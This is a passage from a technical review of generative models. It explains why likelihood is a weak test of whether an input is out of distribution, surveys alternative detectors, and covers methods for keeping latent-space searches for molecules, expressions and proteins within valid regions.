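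Some later methods build more directly on discriminator rejection sampling. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several for GANs and one for normalizing flows, which are generators built from invertible steps. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) applies the idea to approximate posteriors over latent codes, using a discriminator to set the acceptance probability. It trains the discriminator for only 5 to 10 epochs between updates and finds that full convergence isn't necessary. Azadi and colleagues, however, got better results on their Gaussian clusters by training to convergence.

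Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for general image generation, and many of them use guidance for much the same purpose as the truncation trick. Guidance commonly works by predicting the noise both with and without the user's prompt, then amplifying the difference. Stronger guidance usually gives images that fit the prompt better but vary less. Unlike truncation, which changes the distribution of starting codes, guidance changes the denoising steps.

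## Why model likelihood is a weak test of whether an input is familiar

A generative model may also be used to screen inputs it didn't produce, such as a photograph from a robot's camera. The obvious guard is to compute the input's likelihood, which is the density the model assigns to it, and reject anything below a threshold. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and some molecule searches apply a similar cutoff to the prior density of latent codes.

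Testing whether an input is familiar differs from testing whether a generated output is valid. For example, a sharp photograph of a horse is a valid picture but unfamiliar to a model trained on clothing. Likelihood is an unreliable test of both, though most experiments have tested it only for familiarity.

### House numbers that score above the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the guard mainly on Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow sends an image x through an invertible network f to a latent code, so it can calculate the density exactly:

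$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Here p_Z is the prior, and the determinant measures how much f expands or shrinks volume around x. They trained separate models on four datasets and scored test images in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
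|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.26 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, not just a few outliers. Raising a minimum-density threshold would therefore exclude many familiar photographs before it excluded a house number.

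Models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet also gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training data. The ImageNet model did the same for CIFAR-10 photographs, but by a modest margin. A VAE and a PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, failed in the same way. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

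Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the gap. The determinant seemed responsible because it gave house numbers their advantage, but a version of Glow with the same determinant for every image still gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

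### Why simple images score high

Their explanation starts from a second-order approximation of the log-likelihood. If the training data p and the unfamiliar data q have the same mean x₀, then

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_p[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\big),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at x₀ and the Σs are the covariances of the data. In the Glow with a constant determinant, the relevant second derivatives are negative whatever the weights, so data with less variance score higher. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three color channels. As the formula predicts, moving an image's pixels toward mid-gray raised its likelihood.

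Low contrast is probably only part of the cause. A Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 with one variance per color channel would favor house-number images over CIFAR-10 images by about 385 bits, roughly an eighth of Glow's gap. The rest may come from the smoothness of the house-number images, since Glow models correlations between neighboring pixels and the Gaussian treats pixels as independent.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. The average log-likelihood of data from a distribution Q under a model P_θ is

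$$\mathbb E_Q[\log p_\theta(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathbb H(Q).$$

The entropy ℍ(Q) measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. Very simple data can therefore have high likelihood under a model that fits them badly.

As a rough check on the Glow figures, suppose each model fit its own dataset perfectly. The entropies would then be 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.06 for house numbers, a difference of about 1.41. The CIFAR-10 model's poor fit to house numbers adds only 0.33 bits, so they still score better than CIFAR-10 images. Images of one constant color are simpler still, and the CIFAR-10 model gave them the lowest, and so best, score of all, 0.589.

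Entropy can't be the whole explanation either. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if the two kinds of image never overlap, a perfect model of one gives the other zero density, however simple those other images are. The trained models must therefore be wrong about house numbers. Earlier work that they review attributes the error to the architecture of flows, which learn local pixel patterns that most images share.

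### The densest image is one that sampling never produces

A model can give an image high density and still almost never generate it. One example is a Gaussian over 3,072 pixel values, with a uniform mid-gray image as its mean and a standard deviation of 30 gray levels in each coordinate. The gray image has the highest density, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical sample. But samples look like colored static and lie in the Gaussian shell described earlier. For about 99% of them, the root-mean-square difference from gray is between 29 and 31 levels. The chance of drawing a sample whose difference is 15 levels or less is below one in 10⁴²⁴.

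The example also shows why density is a poor test of generated outputs. As with latent codes, the average of two samples lies well inside the shell, and here its density is about 10³³³ times theirs. A blend of two images would therefore pass a density threshold more easily than either original. Real images are not Gaussian, but the graying experiment suggests the same problem for them.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that a flow model trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to unfamiliar images.

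### Density depends on how one describes the data

Even a perfect density model would not settle which inputs are unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes with the coordinates. If an invertible function f re-describes the data, then

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

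Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides spread evenly between 1 and 2 meters. The probability density over side length is the same for every cube, but the density over volume is four times as high for the smallest cubes as for the largest. A rule that treats low density as unusual would therefore flag the large cubes if we measured volume but not if we measured side length.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, a detector's result should not depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. Under weak assumptions, a change of coordinates can make the density of any continuous distribution equal to one everywhere on a cube, so a density threshold can't separate any two points. Other changes of coordinates can reverse the ranking of points by density, even by altering a single dimension.

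Nobody would choose coordinates to defeat a detector, and some describe an image more usefully than others. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that the choice still carries an assumption about what counts as unusual, and that researchers should state it. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show that likelihood is the best possible detector under one such assumption, that unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. Images of house numbers are not spread uniformly over pixel space, and what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates.

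### Testing batches for typicality

If familiar inputs have typical densities and not the highest ones, a guard should also refuse densities that are too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, do this for a batch of M inputs by computing

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat{\mathbb H}\right|,$$

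where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of M held-out familiar examples and take the value that 99% of these batches stay below. In the Gaussian example, a single gray image would be about 39 standard deviations from the average.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test caught with Glow. It wrongly flagged 1–2% of familiar batches.

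| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces the effect of random variation between images. But the whole batch has to come from one source, so the test is better suited to detecting that a camera has moved to a new building than to finding one strange picture among many ordinary ones. An ordinary t-test on the same likelihoods did about as well, so the gain comes mainly from averaging and from rejecting high likelihoods, not from how the threshold is set.

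The test fails when the two sets of likelihoods coincide. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces, so larger batches don't help. The same problem occurred with a PixelCNN trained on clothing and tested on letters, where the test detected only 1% of batches, even with 25 images per batch. The test could detect the letters when it used Glow or the VAE, so its success depends on the model as well as the data.

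### Comparing the likelihood with a reference

A likelihood ratio compares the trained model's density p_θ(x) with a reference density r(x) and refuses inputs for which p_θ(x)/r(x) is low. The entropy cancels on average, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show:

$$\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The ratio of the model's density to a reference density is also the same in every coordinate system, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Thresholding the model's density alone implicitly assumes a constant reference density, and choosing a reference makes that assumption explicit.

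Researchers have used several references. Jie Ren and colleagues trained a background model on randomly altered training images, and Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on millions of unrelated pictures. Joan Serrà and colleagues used an image compressor, which needs no training. A simple image compresses to a small file, so the length of the file can correct for complexity. If L(x) is the compressed length in bits per dimension, an input is suspicious when

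$$S(x)=-\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x)$$

is high, with the likelihood measured in the same units.

Ratios can judge a single input, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the results of ratio methods as strong, though several of these methods work poorly with VAEs. They can also fail when the reference fits the unfamiliar data even worse than the trained model does, because the formula then gives a high ratio and the input passes.

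In the Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) tested several scores on VAEs, one image at a time. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Trained on MNIST, tested on clothing | Trained on clothing, tested on MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.611 |
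| Typicality | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.598 |
| Complexity correction | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.959 |

The complexity correction fixed the two hard cases but completely reversed the result on the easy one. Clothing images are complex, and the correction apparently subtracted so much for their complexity that it outweighed their low likelihood. This may be partly because the VAE's likelihood need not be on the same scale as a file size. Even so, nobody could use the correction safely without knowing whether unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

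### Adding the local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use only the trained model. They reason that because probability is density times volume, a thin enough region can have high density and still hold almost no probability. Their example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one is a flat disk, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The unfamiliar one is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and the model gives it a small weight δ. The density at the needle's center is about δσ/ε times that at the disk's center. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the needle's center is about 100 times as dense as the disk's, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

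Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a point can move while staying near the manifold. It is two for the disk and one for the needle. To estimate it with a diffusion model, one adds a little noise to an input many times and records the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy. These directions point back toward the manifold, so counting the independent ones gives the number of directions that leave it.

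The guard accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. Kamkari and colleagues report that this matched or beat the best existing detectors built on the same models. Dimension also explains why models assign misleadingly high density to unfamiliar data of lower dimension, but not of higher dimension. If a model assigned high density to higher-dimensional data, it would also assign them substantial probability and would generate them. The guard will probably reject familiar but plain images. A photograph of a clear sky, for example, has low local dimension because it can vary in few ways, even if the training set contains many like it.

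### Detectors built on diffusion models

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as those from earlier generative models. Järve and colleagues ask whether these limitations come from modelling pixels, and train a diffusion model on the features of a pretrained image classifier instead. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies to features, but good features add knowledge about which differences matter.

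Many diffusion-based detectors use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They add noise to an input, have the model remove it and measure how much the result differs from the original, assuming that the model restores familiar inputs better. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the error from a single denoising step to detect unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning. This approach matched or beat the methods it was compared with on three standard anomaly-detection datasets, and the paper describes the error as a reliable general indicator of unfamiliar inputs.

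Results on images are less encouraging. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports that diffusion models can restore unfamiliar inputs at least as well as familiar ones. Smooth images are easy to restore whatever they show, so this may be the same problem as with the house numbers. *DUO* combines the restoration error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, which raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest competitors. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the denoiser's estimate, which describes how uncertain the clean image remains given the noisy one.

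### Unfamiliar inputs and holes in the latent space

A VAE also gives every input a latent code, and Glazunov studies where the codes of unfamiliar inputs land. He trained a VAE with a spherical latent space on the digits 0 and 1, whose codes formed two clusters with a gap between them. When he encoded other digits, many landed in the gap. For larger experiments he used an ordinary latent space but limited how quickly the encoder's output could change with its input, so that every input had to land in a bounded region. He reasons that the only free space left for unfamiliar inputs is then in the gaps between familiar ones.

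To detect a hole, he draws several codes z from the encoder's distribution for an input x and computes the log-likelihood of x given each code, log p(x|z). The hole indicator is the standard deviation of these values. In a hole the decoder's output changes quickly, so nearby codes should give very different values. The indicator's AUROCs on the three tests in the table above were 0.999, 0.997 and 0.918. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's disagreement score, which needs many sampled decoders, got 0.990, 0.964 and 0.812 in the same comparison.

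The indicator clearly works better than likelihood on the hard pairs, but that doesn't prove that holes are the reason. With a Gaussian decoder of mean f and variance σ², a small change Δ in the code changes log p(x|z) by about

$$\frac{(x-f(z))^\top J(z)\,\Delta}{\sigma^2}.$$

This score grows with both the reconstruction error and the steepness of the decoder, so an input that the decoder rebuilds badly can score high anywhere. Glazunov found that detection got worse when he made the decoder smoother, which is consistent with both his explanation and this one. On the sphere, where the other digits visibly land in the gap, plain likelihood detected them better than the hole indicator did (AUROC 0.971 against 0.891).

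Glazunov also tested adversarial images designed to fool a classifier. These were created without the VAE, but its hole indicator still detected many of them. On MNIST, the AUROC was 1.000 for a fast one-step attack and 0.922 for an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On house numbers, the AUROC for the second attack was only 0.774.

Attacks aimed at the VAE's own encoder are easier to tell apart from unfamiliar inputs. Glazunov uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to adjust a suspicious input's latent code to fit the input better, then decodes it again. For encoder attacks on MNIST, this raised the similarity between input and reconstruction by about 0.4 (1 is a perfect match). For unfamiliar images and attacks on the classifier, similarity changed by less than 0.1.

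### An unfamiliar input may be harmless

A robot that has learned to drive under white ceilings can probably drive under black ones. A guard that stops the robot under a black ceiling has correctly detected an unfamiliar input but has not made the robot safer. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures uncertainty about the robot's task, which is avoiding collisions.

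They train a VAE on familiar camera images and a separate set of networks to predict collisions. When a new image arrives, they encode it, draw several codes and decode each into an image that resembles the training data. The networks then predict the time to a collision for each decoded image. If the predictions have mean μ and standard deviation s, the car asks for human help when

$$\mu-\beta s<2\text{ seconds},$$

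where a larger β makes it more cautious. A black ceiling may come back as a white one in every decoded image, which leaves the predictions in agreement. An unfamiliar obstacle may come back as several different things, which makes them disagree.

The data come from a small car that drove in one building for training and in another for testing. The table shows the share of crashes each guard would have prevented at different shares of autonomous driving time, assuming that human help always prevents a crash.

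| Guard | 50% autonomous | 70% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| One collision network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Several collision networks | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Several networks, with VAE | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

Handing over control at random half the time would avert about half the crashes, so the likelihood guard did worse than chance. This is possibly because the view from a car about to hit a wall is mostly wall, a simple image with a high likelihood. Most of the benefit came from predicting collisions at all. Passing images through the VAE added one or two points at the first two levels and made results slightly worse at 90%.

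The VAE should turn an unfamiliar input into valid, familiar-looking outputs, but those outputs can be wrong about the scene. If every decoded image replaced a traffic cone with empty floor, the predictions would agree and the car would drive on. In a simulation with unfamiliar cones, uncertainty rose when a cone came into view, but McAllister and colleagues do not guarantee that it always will.

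Their results also complicate Glazunov's account of holes. Unfamiliar images mostly received codes that were rare in training, and seldom ones that were absent from it. They judged this from a two-dimensional map of a 32-dimensional latent space, and such a map can hide gaps. Their encoder also had no limit on its steepness, so the two studies may have produced different latent spaces.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) accounts for the task by using a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and the scientific prediction a model makes from it. After 500 passes through the training data, this likelihood clearly tracked the size of the prediction error. Versions with less training were less informative. An undertrained diffusion model still returns a likelihood for every input, so anyone using such a guard would first have to check it against known errors.

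## Searching a latent space without drifting into invalid regions

A search through latent space can go much further from the training data than random sampling does, because it selects codes by their predicted scores and nothing stops it where the decoder becomes unreliable.

Latent-space optimization looks for the code whose decoded output scores highest on an objective f. If g is the decoder, the goal is

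$$z^*=\arg\max_z f(g(z)).$$

Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues introduced this approach for molecules in 2018. Searching over codes is much easier than searching over molecules because a code can change by any amount, while a molecule can change only by whole atoms and bonds. Measuring the score f may take a laboratory experiment, so the search relies on a quick prediction of it.

Gradient ascent uses a property network, trained alongside the VAE to predict the score from the code. The search repeatedly moves the code in the direction that raises the predicted score. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the codes measured so far. It picks the next code by weighing the predicted score against its uncertainty, then decodes it, measures the result and refits the surrogate.

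Both methods tend to select codes whose scores they overestimate. Suppose 1,000 codes all have a true score of zero, with half of them near the data and half far from it. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 near the data and 1 far from it, the highest prediction will be about 3 and will almost certainly belong to a distant code.

Even with accurate predictions, a search can end in an invalid region if the objective ignores validity. In *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021) trained a VAE on images of the digit 3 and searched for the thickest one, as measured by total brightness. Without a constraint, such a search ends at a white blob, which has the highest score but is not a 3. To prevent this, they measure the decoder's epistemic uncertainty and keep the search where it is low.

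### Measuring disagreement about a whole string

Notin and colleagues sample decoders using test-time dropout. With strings of characters, they can't simply average the outputs and compute a variance. They instead use the mutual information between the output y and the decoder weights θ:

$$I(z)=\mathcal H\big(\mathbb E_\theta\,p(y|z,\theta)\big)-\mathbb E_\theta\,\mathcal H\big(p(y|z,\theta)\big).$$

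Here 𝓗 is entropy. The first term is the unpredictability of the output when the decoder is chosen at random, and the second is the average unpredictability when the decoder is known. If half the decoders always output C and half always output N, the terms are ln 2 and 0, so the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every decoder outputs C or N with equal probability, both terms are ln 2 and the mutual information is zero. The output is equally uncertain in both cases, but the decoders disagree only in the first.

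Calculating the decoder's uncertainty exactly requires summing over all possible strings. The molecule decoder writes up to 120 characters from an alphabet of 35, including a blank, which allows about 10¹⁸⁵ strings. A common shortcut estimates the uncertainty of each character given the characters before it, and adds these up. Notin and colleagues object that this discards the dependencies between characters.

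Such a sum can overstate the mutual information. In an extreme case, half the decoders output C in all 120 positions and half output N. The first character identifies which half a decoder belongs to, so the other 119 add no information, and the mutual information is 0.69. A sum that weights all decoders equally at every position counts the same disagreement 120 times and returns 83. A familiar code with many small, repeated disagreements could therefore look more uncertain than an unfamiliar one.

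Their own estimator judges whole strings. It samples one decoder and generates a string from it. It then samples M more decoders, calculates the probability pₘ that each assigns to that string, and averages these to get p̄. The string contributes

$$\frac{1}{\bar p}\left[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\ln p_m-\bar p\ln\bar p\right],$$

and the estimate is the average contribution over N strings. This is importance sampling: it concentrates on strings that the decoders are likely to produce, and dividing by p̄ corrects for likely strings appearing more often. In tests on molecules, its relative spread between runs was 2 to 10 times smaller than that of an estimate from uniformly random strings, almost none of which a decoder would ever produce.

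If wₘ is each decoder's share of the total probability, the contribution simplifies to

$$\ln M+\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\ln w_m.$$

The uncertainty score is zero when all the decoders find the string equally likely. With 100 decoders, it is 0.69 if 50 of them give the string equal probability and the rest give it none, and 4.6 if only one gives it any probability. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's disagreement score is also calculated from each decoder's share of the total probability, so the two methods measure nearly the same thing and are similarly sensitive on long outputs.

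The estimates for molecules used 100 strings and 100 decoders, or 10,000 string probabilities per latent code. Notin and colleagues acknowledge that this slows every step of the search but consider it worthwhile when measuring a candidate is expensive.

The first test of the estimator used four sets of latent codes: encoded training molecules, encoded test molecules, draws from the prior, and distant codes drawn from a Gaussian with ten times the prior's standard deviation. Uncertainty was clearly higher for the distant codes and overlapped strongly for the other three sets. The character-by-character estimate, however, gave low uncertainty to most of the distant codes. The test is easy because, in 56 dimensions, the distant codes have a norm of about 75, compared with about 7.5 for ordinary draws from the prior. It doesn't show whether the estimator can find holes within the prior.

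### Penalizing or censoring uncertain codes

One way to use the estimate is to subtract a multiple of it from the objective, so the surrogate learns to predict f(g(z)) − αI(z). Notin and colleagues report that this did not work well, and suggest that the penalty discourages moving in any direction where the score and the uncertainty rise together, even if the uncertainty is still acceptable.

Censoring worked better. It leaves the objective unchanged and rejects codes whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the values for the training data. Gradient ascent rejects any step that would cross the threshold. Bayesian optimization proposes 20 codes at a time and takes the one with the best predicted score among those below the threshold. If none is below it, the search takes the least uncertain of the 20, even though that code is above the threshold.

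They compared this with censoring by prior density, which rejects codes that are improbable under the standard Gaussian. That density depends only on a code's distance from the origin, so the rule confines the search to a ball. The rule doesn't use the decoder, and it accepts codes in the nearly empty center of the ball.

The goal of the arithmetic expression test was to build a formula close to x sin(x²)/3 from a small grammar. The score was −ln(1 + MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error between the candidate and the target. With Bayesian optimization, 77% of the decoded expressions were valid without a guard, 76% with prior-density censoring and 98% with the whole-string estimate. The character-by-character estimate reached 96% on these expressions of at most 19 characters, which suggests that its weakness matters less for short strings.

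Scores also improved slightly with the guard. The ten best expressions averaged −0.96 without it and −0.70 with it. A formula equal to zero everywhere would score about −1.05, so the unguarded search did barely better than that. Gradient ascent did better, with a best score of −0.32 without the guard and −0.13 with it.

### What penalized logP rewards

The molecule experiments maximized penalized logP:

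$$\widehat{\log P}(x)-\widehat{\mathrm{SAS}}(x)-\widehat{\mathrm{cycle}}(x).$$

LogP is the logarithm of the ratio of a compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water when it is dissolved in both. SAS estimates how hard the molecule is to make, and the last term counts rings with more than six atoms. The hats mean that each term is rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one over the training molecules, so the training molecules score zero on average.

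The objective therefore rewards oily molecules that look easy to make. LogP can keep rising as a molecule gets larger and oilier, while reducing the two penalties can improve the score by only a few points. The formula does not require the molecule to be stable, safe or useful as a drug.

The table shows the share of valid proposals from Bayesian optimization with a VAE that generates molecules as character strings, with the best score in parentheses. The bound limits how far each latent coordinate can go.

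| Search bound | No guard | Prior density | Character by character | Whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% (4.0) | 30% (4.2) | 21% (4.1) | 33% (4.5) |
| 10 | 1% (3.9) | 3% (2.9) | 2% (5.9) | 11% (6.6) |
| 15 | 1% (10.3) | 1% (3.9) | 1% (6.7) | 5% (27.6) |

At the narrowest bound, prior-density censoring did almost as well as the whole-string estimate. At the widest, only the whole-string estimate helped, and even then only about five of the 100 molecules generated in each run were valid. Lowering the threshold from the 99th percentile to the median raised validity from 33% to 55% at the narrowest bound but hardly changed it at the widest. This is probably because very few distant proposals fell below any of the thresholds, so the search usually had to take the least uncertain one.

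The score of 27.6 is also less impressive than it looks, because a string only has to parse to count as valid, and a molecule with that score must have a logP more than 20 standard deviations above the training average.

With gradient ascent, the simpler rule of censoring by prior density raised validity from 4% to 57%, compared with 21% for the whole-string estimate. Its best score was lower, at 4.8 against 5.8.

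Notin and colleagues also searched the latent space of a junction-tree VAE, which assembles molecules from chemical fragments and always produces valid ones. They judged the ten highest-scoring molecules from each gradient-ascent run with filters that remove compounds likely to be unstable, reactive or hard to make.

| Guard | Best raw score | Top ten that pass the filters | Best score after filtering |
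|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Prior density | 3.0 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Whole string | 8.4 | 89% | 7.7 |

Over ten runs, 1% corresponds to one molecule. Censoring uncertain codes lowered the raw score by nearly two-thirds, but almost all of the lost score came from molecules that would have failed the filters. Both guards kept quality high, and the whole-string estimate allowed much better scores than the other.

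Raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile increased the best raw score to 15.3 but lowered the pass rate to 69%. With Bayesian optimization, the whole-string estimate raised the pass rate only from 18% to 47%. Prior-density censoring reached only 23%, because nearly every proposal was beyond its limit and the search defaulted to the one closest to the origin.

### Changing the decoder

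Matt Kusner and colleagues built syntax into the decoder. Their Grammar VAE generates a string by choosing grammar rules instead of characters, and at each step it can choose only from the rules that apply. For arithmetic, one rule expands an expression into a sum and another wraps an expression in parentheses, so the decoder can't leave a parenthesis open. Hanjun Dai and colleagues extended the idea to further constraints on programs and molecules.

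Notin and colleagues object that someone has to write new rules for each kind of data, and that some kinds, such as handwritten digits, have no obvious rules. The junction-tree results also show that a search can find almost no molecules worth making even when the decoder produces only valid ones.

Austin Tripp and colleagues instead retrain the model during the search. They add the molecules found so far to the training data and give high-scoring ones more weight, which extends the region covered by the decoder's training data toward the search's target. With a junction-tree VAE, the median best penalized logP over five runs was 21.2, compared with 5.3 for the model's original Bayesian search. But the unguarded gradient ascent reached 23.7 without retraining, and nearly all of its best molecules failed the quality filters. So we can't tell from the raw score whether retraining produced better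 molecules or just more extreme ones.

### Searching on the Gaussian shell

In *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025) warn that retraining a large network on a few new measurements risks overfitting. They leave the VAE unchanged and question two other common practices in latent-space search.

One problem is the shape of the search region, which is usually a cube with every coordinate between −δ and δ. In a 128-dimensional VAE for molecules, 95% of a sample of 5,000 training molecules had codes within a shell 0.06 thick. A random point in a d-dimensional cube has a norm of about δ√(d/3). For the 56-dimensional VAE in the table above, the norm is about 22, 43 and 65 at the three search bounds, while the prior's shell is at 7.5. This mismatch probably explains much of the fall in validity. Shrinking the cube doesn't solve the problem. With δ = √3, random points are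 at the right distance on average, but the cube still includes the empty center, and its corners are 1.7 times too far out.

The other habit is fitting the surrogate to latent codes. A VAE can place similar molecules far apart, and its decoder can turn one code into several molecules with different scores. Their method, COWBOYS, fits the Gaussian process to the molecules themselves. It counts the chemical features of each molecule in a vector m and measures similarity by

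$$K(m,m')=\sigma^2\,\frac{m\cdot m'}{\|m\|^2+\|m'\|^2-m\cdot m'}.$$

To propose a molecule, COWBOYS samples a code from

$$p(z\mid f(h(z))>f^*)\;\propto\;P\big(f(h(z))>f^*\big)\,p(z),$$

where h(z) is the most likely decoded molecule, f* is the best score so far and p(z) is the prior. The search thus favors codes that are both typical of the prior and likely to beat the current best. It uses a variant of the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson sampler, whose standard form proposes

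$$z'=\sqrt{1-b^2}\;z+b\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where b sets the size of the step. The squared weights add up to one, so a code that starts on the shell stays close to it. The sampler then accepts or rejects the move according to how it changes the probability of an improvement.

Moss and colleagues compared COWBOYS with seven other methods on 25 molecule-design tasks, allowing 300 evaluations for each. It had the highest average score on 19 tasks, although many of the differences were within one standard deviation over five runs. On one task, matching the chemical formula C₇H₈N₂O₂, it scored a perfect 1.00, and the next best method scored 0.88. It did badly on plain logP, scoring 10.7, while a method that searches along random lines in latent space scored 19.5. This objective rewards extreme molecules, so keeping to the shell may lower the score.

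In another comparison, methods that searched an unchanged latent space still scored lower after 4,000 steps than COWBOYS did after 100. These tests measure scores, not the share of invalid proposals. Some use SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule, so the remaining question in those tests is how good the molecules are. The shell can also contain holes where the VAE had no training data, and COWBOYS has no term that avoids them.

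### Small search spaces inside diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the latent is usually as large as the output. One video generator has 4,308,480 latent coordinates, far too many for Bayesian optimization. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, construct a much smaller search space from a few examples. They choose K latents, called seeds, and combine them:

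$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kz_k,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^2=1,\qquad w_k\ge0.$$

For independent Gaussian seeds with unit variance, the variance of the combination is the sum of the squared weights, which is one. An equal mix of three seeds gives each a weight of 0.58. An ordinary average would use 0.33, making the norm 42% too small. With two perpendicular seeds, the formula reduces to spherical interpolation.

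A smooth map then converts each point in a cube with K − 1 dimensions into a valid set of weights. An ordinary optimizer can search this cube safely because every point corresponds to a latent near the shell. Willis and colleagues call the cube a surrogate latent space. Building it requires no retraining, but it covers only mixtures of the chosen seeds, so the best possible output may lie outside it.

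The seeds also need to be nearly perpendicular, as independent draws in high dimensions are. If two seeds were 60 degrees apart, for example because they came from similar images, an equal mix would have a norm 22% too large.

In an image test, the model received only the prompt "A vehicle", while the score measured agreement with a more specific hidden prompt. Bayesian optimization over mixtures clearly beat choosing the best of many random samples, but only when the mixtures were normalized. Searching the full latent space with CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer, produced only black images. Constraining the latents therefore made a large difference, although the test did not count the effort of finding good seeds.

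In a harder test, RFdiffusion, a protein generator, designed proteins of 600 amino acids. The score was the error between each designed structure and the structure AlphaFold2 predicted for it, and a design passed if this error was low enough. After 200 evaluations, the best random sample in the median run had an error of 2.33, and no design passed. A search over mixtures of 24 random seeds reached 1.19, with seven passing designs. Choosing the seeds from 100 earlier samples improved this to 1.08 and 12 passing designs, but the 200 evaluations do not include those samples. The usual standard also limits AlphaFold2's own estimate of its error, and the designs did not meet that limit.

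The advantage was smaller when Willis and colleagues counted every evaluation. They used Boltz-2, a structure predictor, to search for a particular shape of the protein calmodulin, and scored similarity to that shape from 0 to 1. With 100 evaluations, their method reached about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the best random sample. With 200, a method that steers the denoising steps did better than theirs, and with 1,000 the two methods tied at about 0.78.

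### Why clipping latents fails

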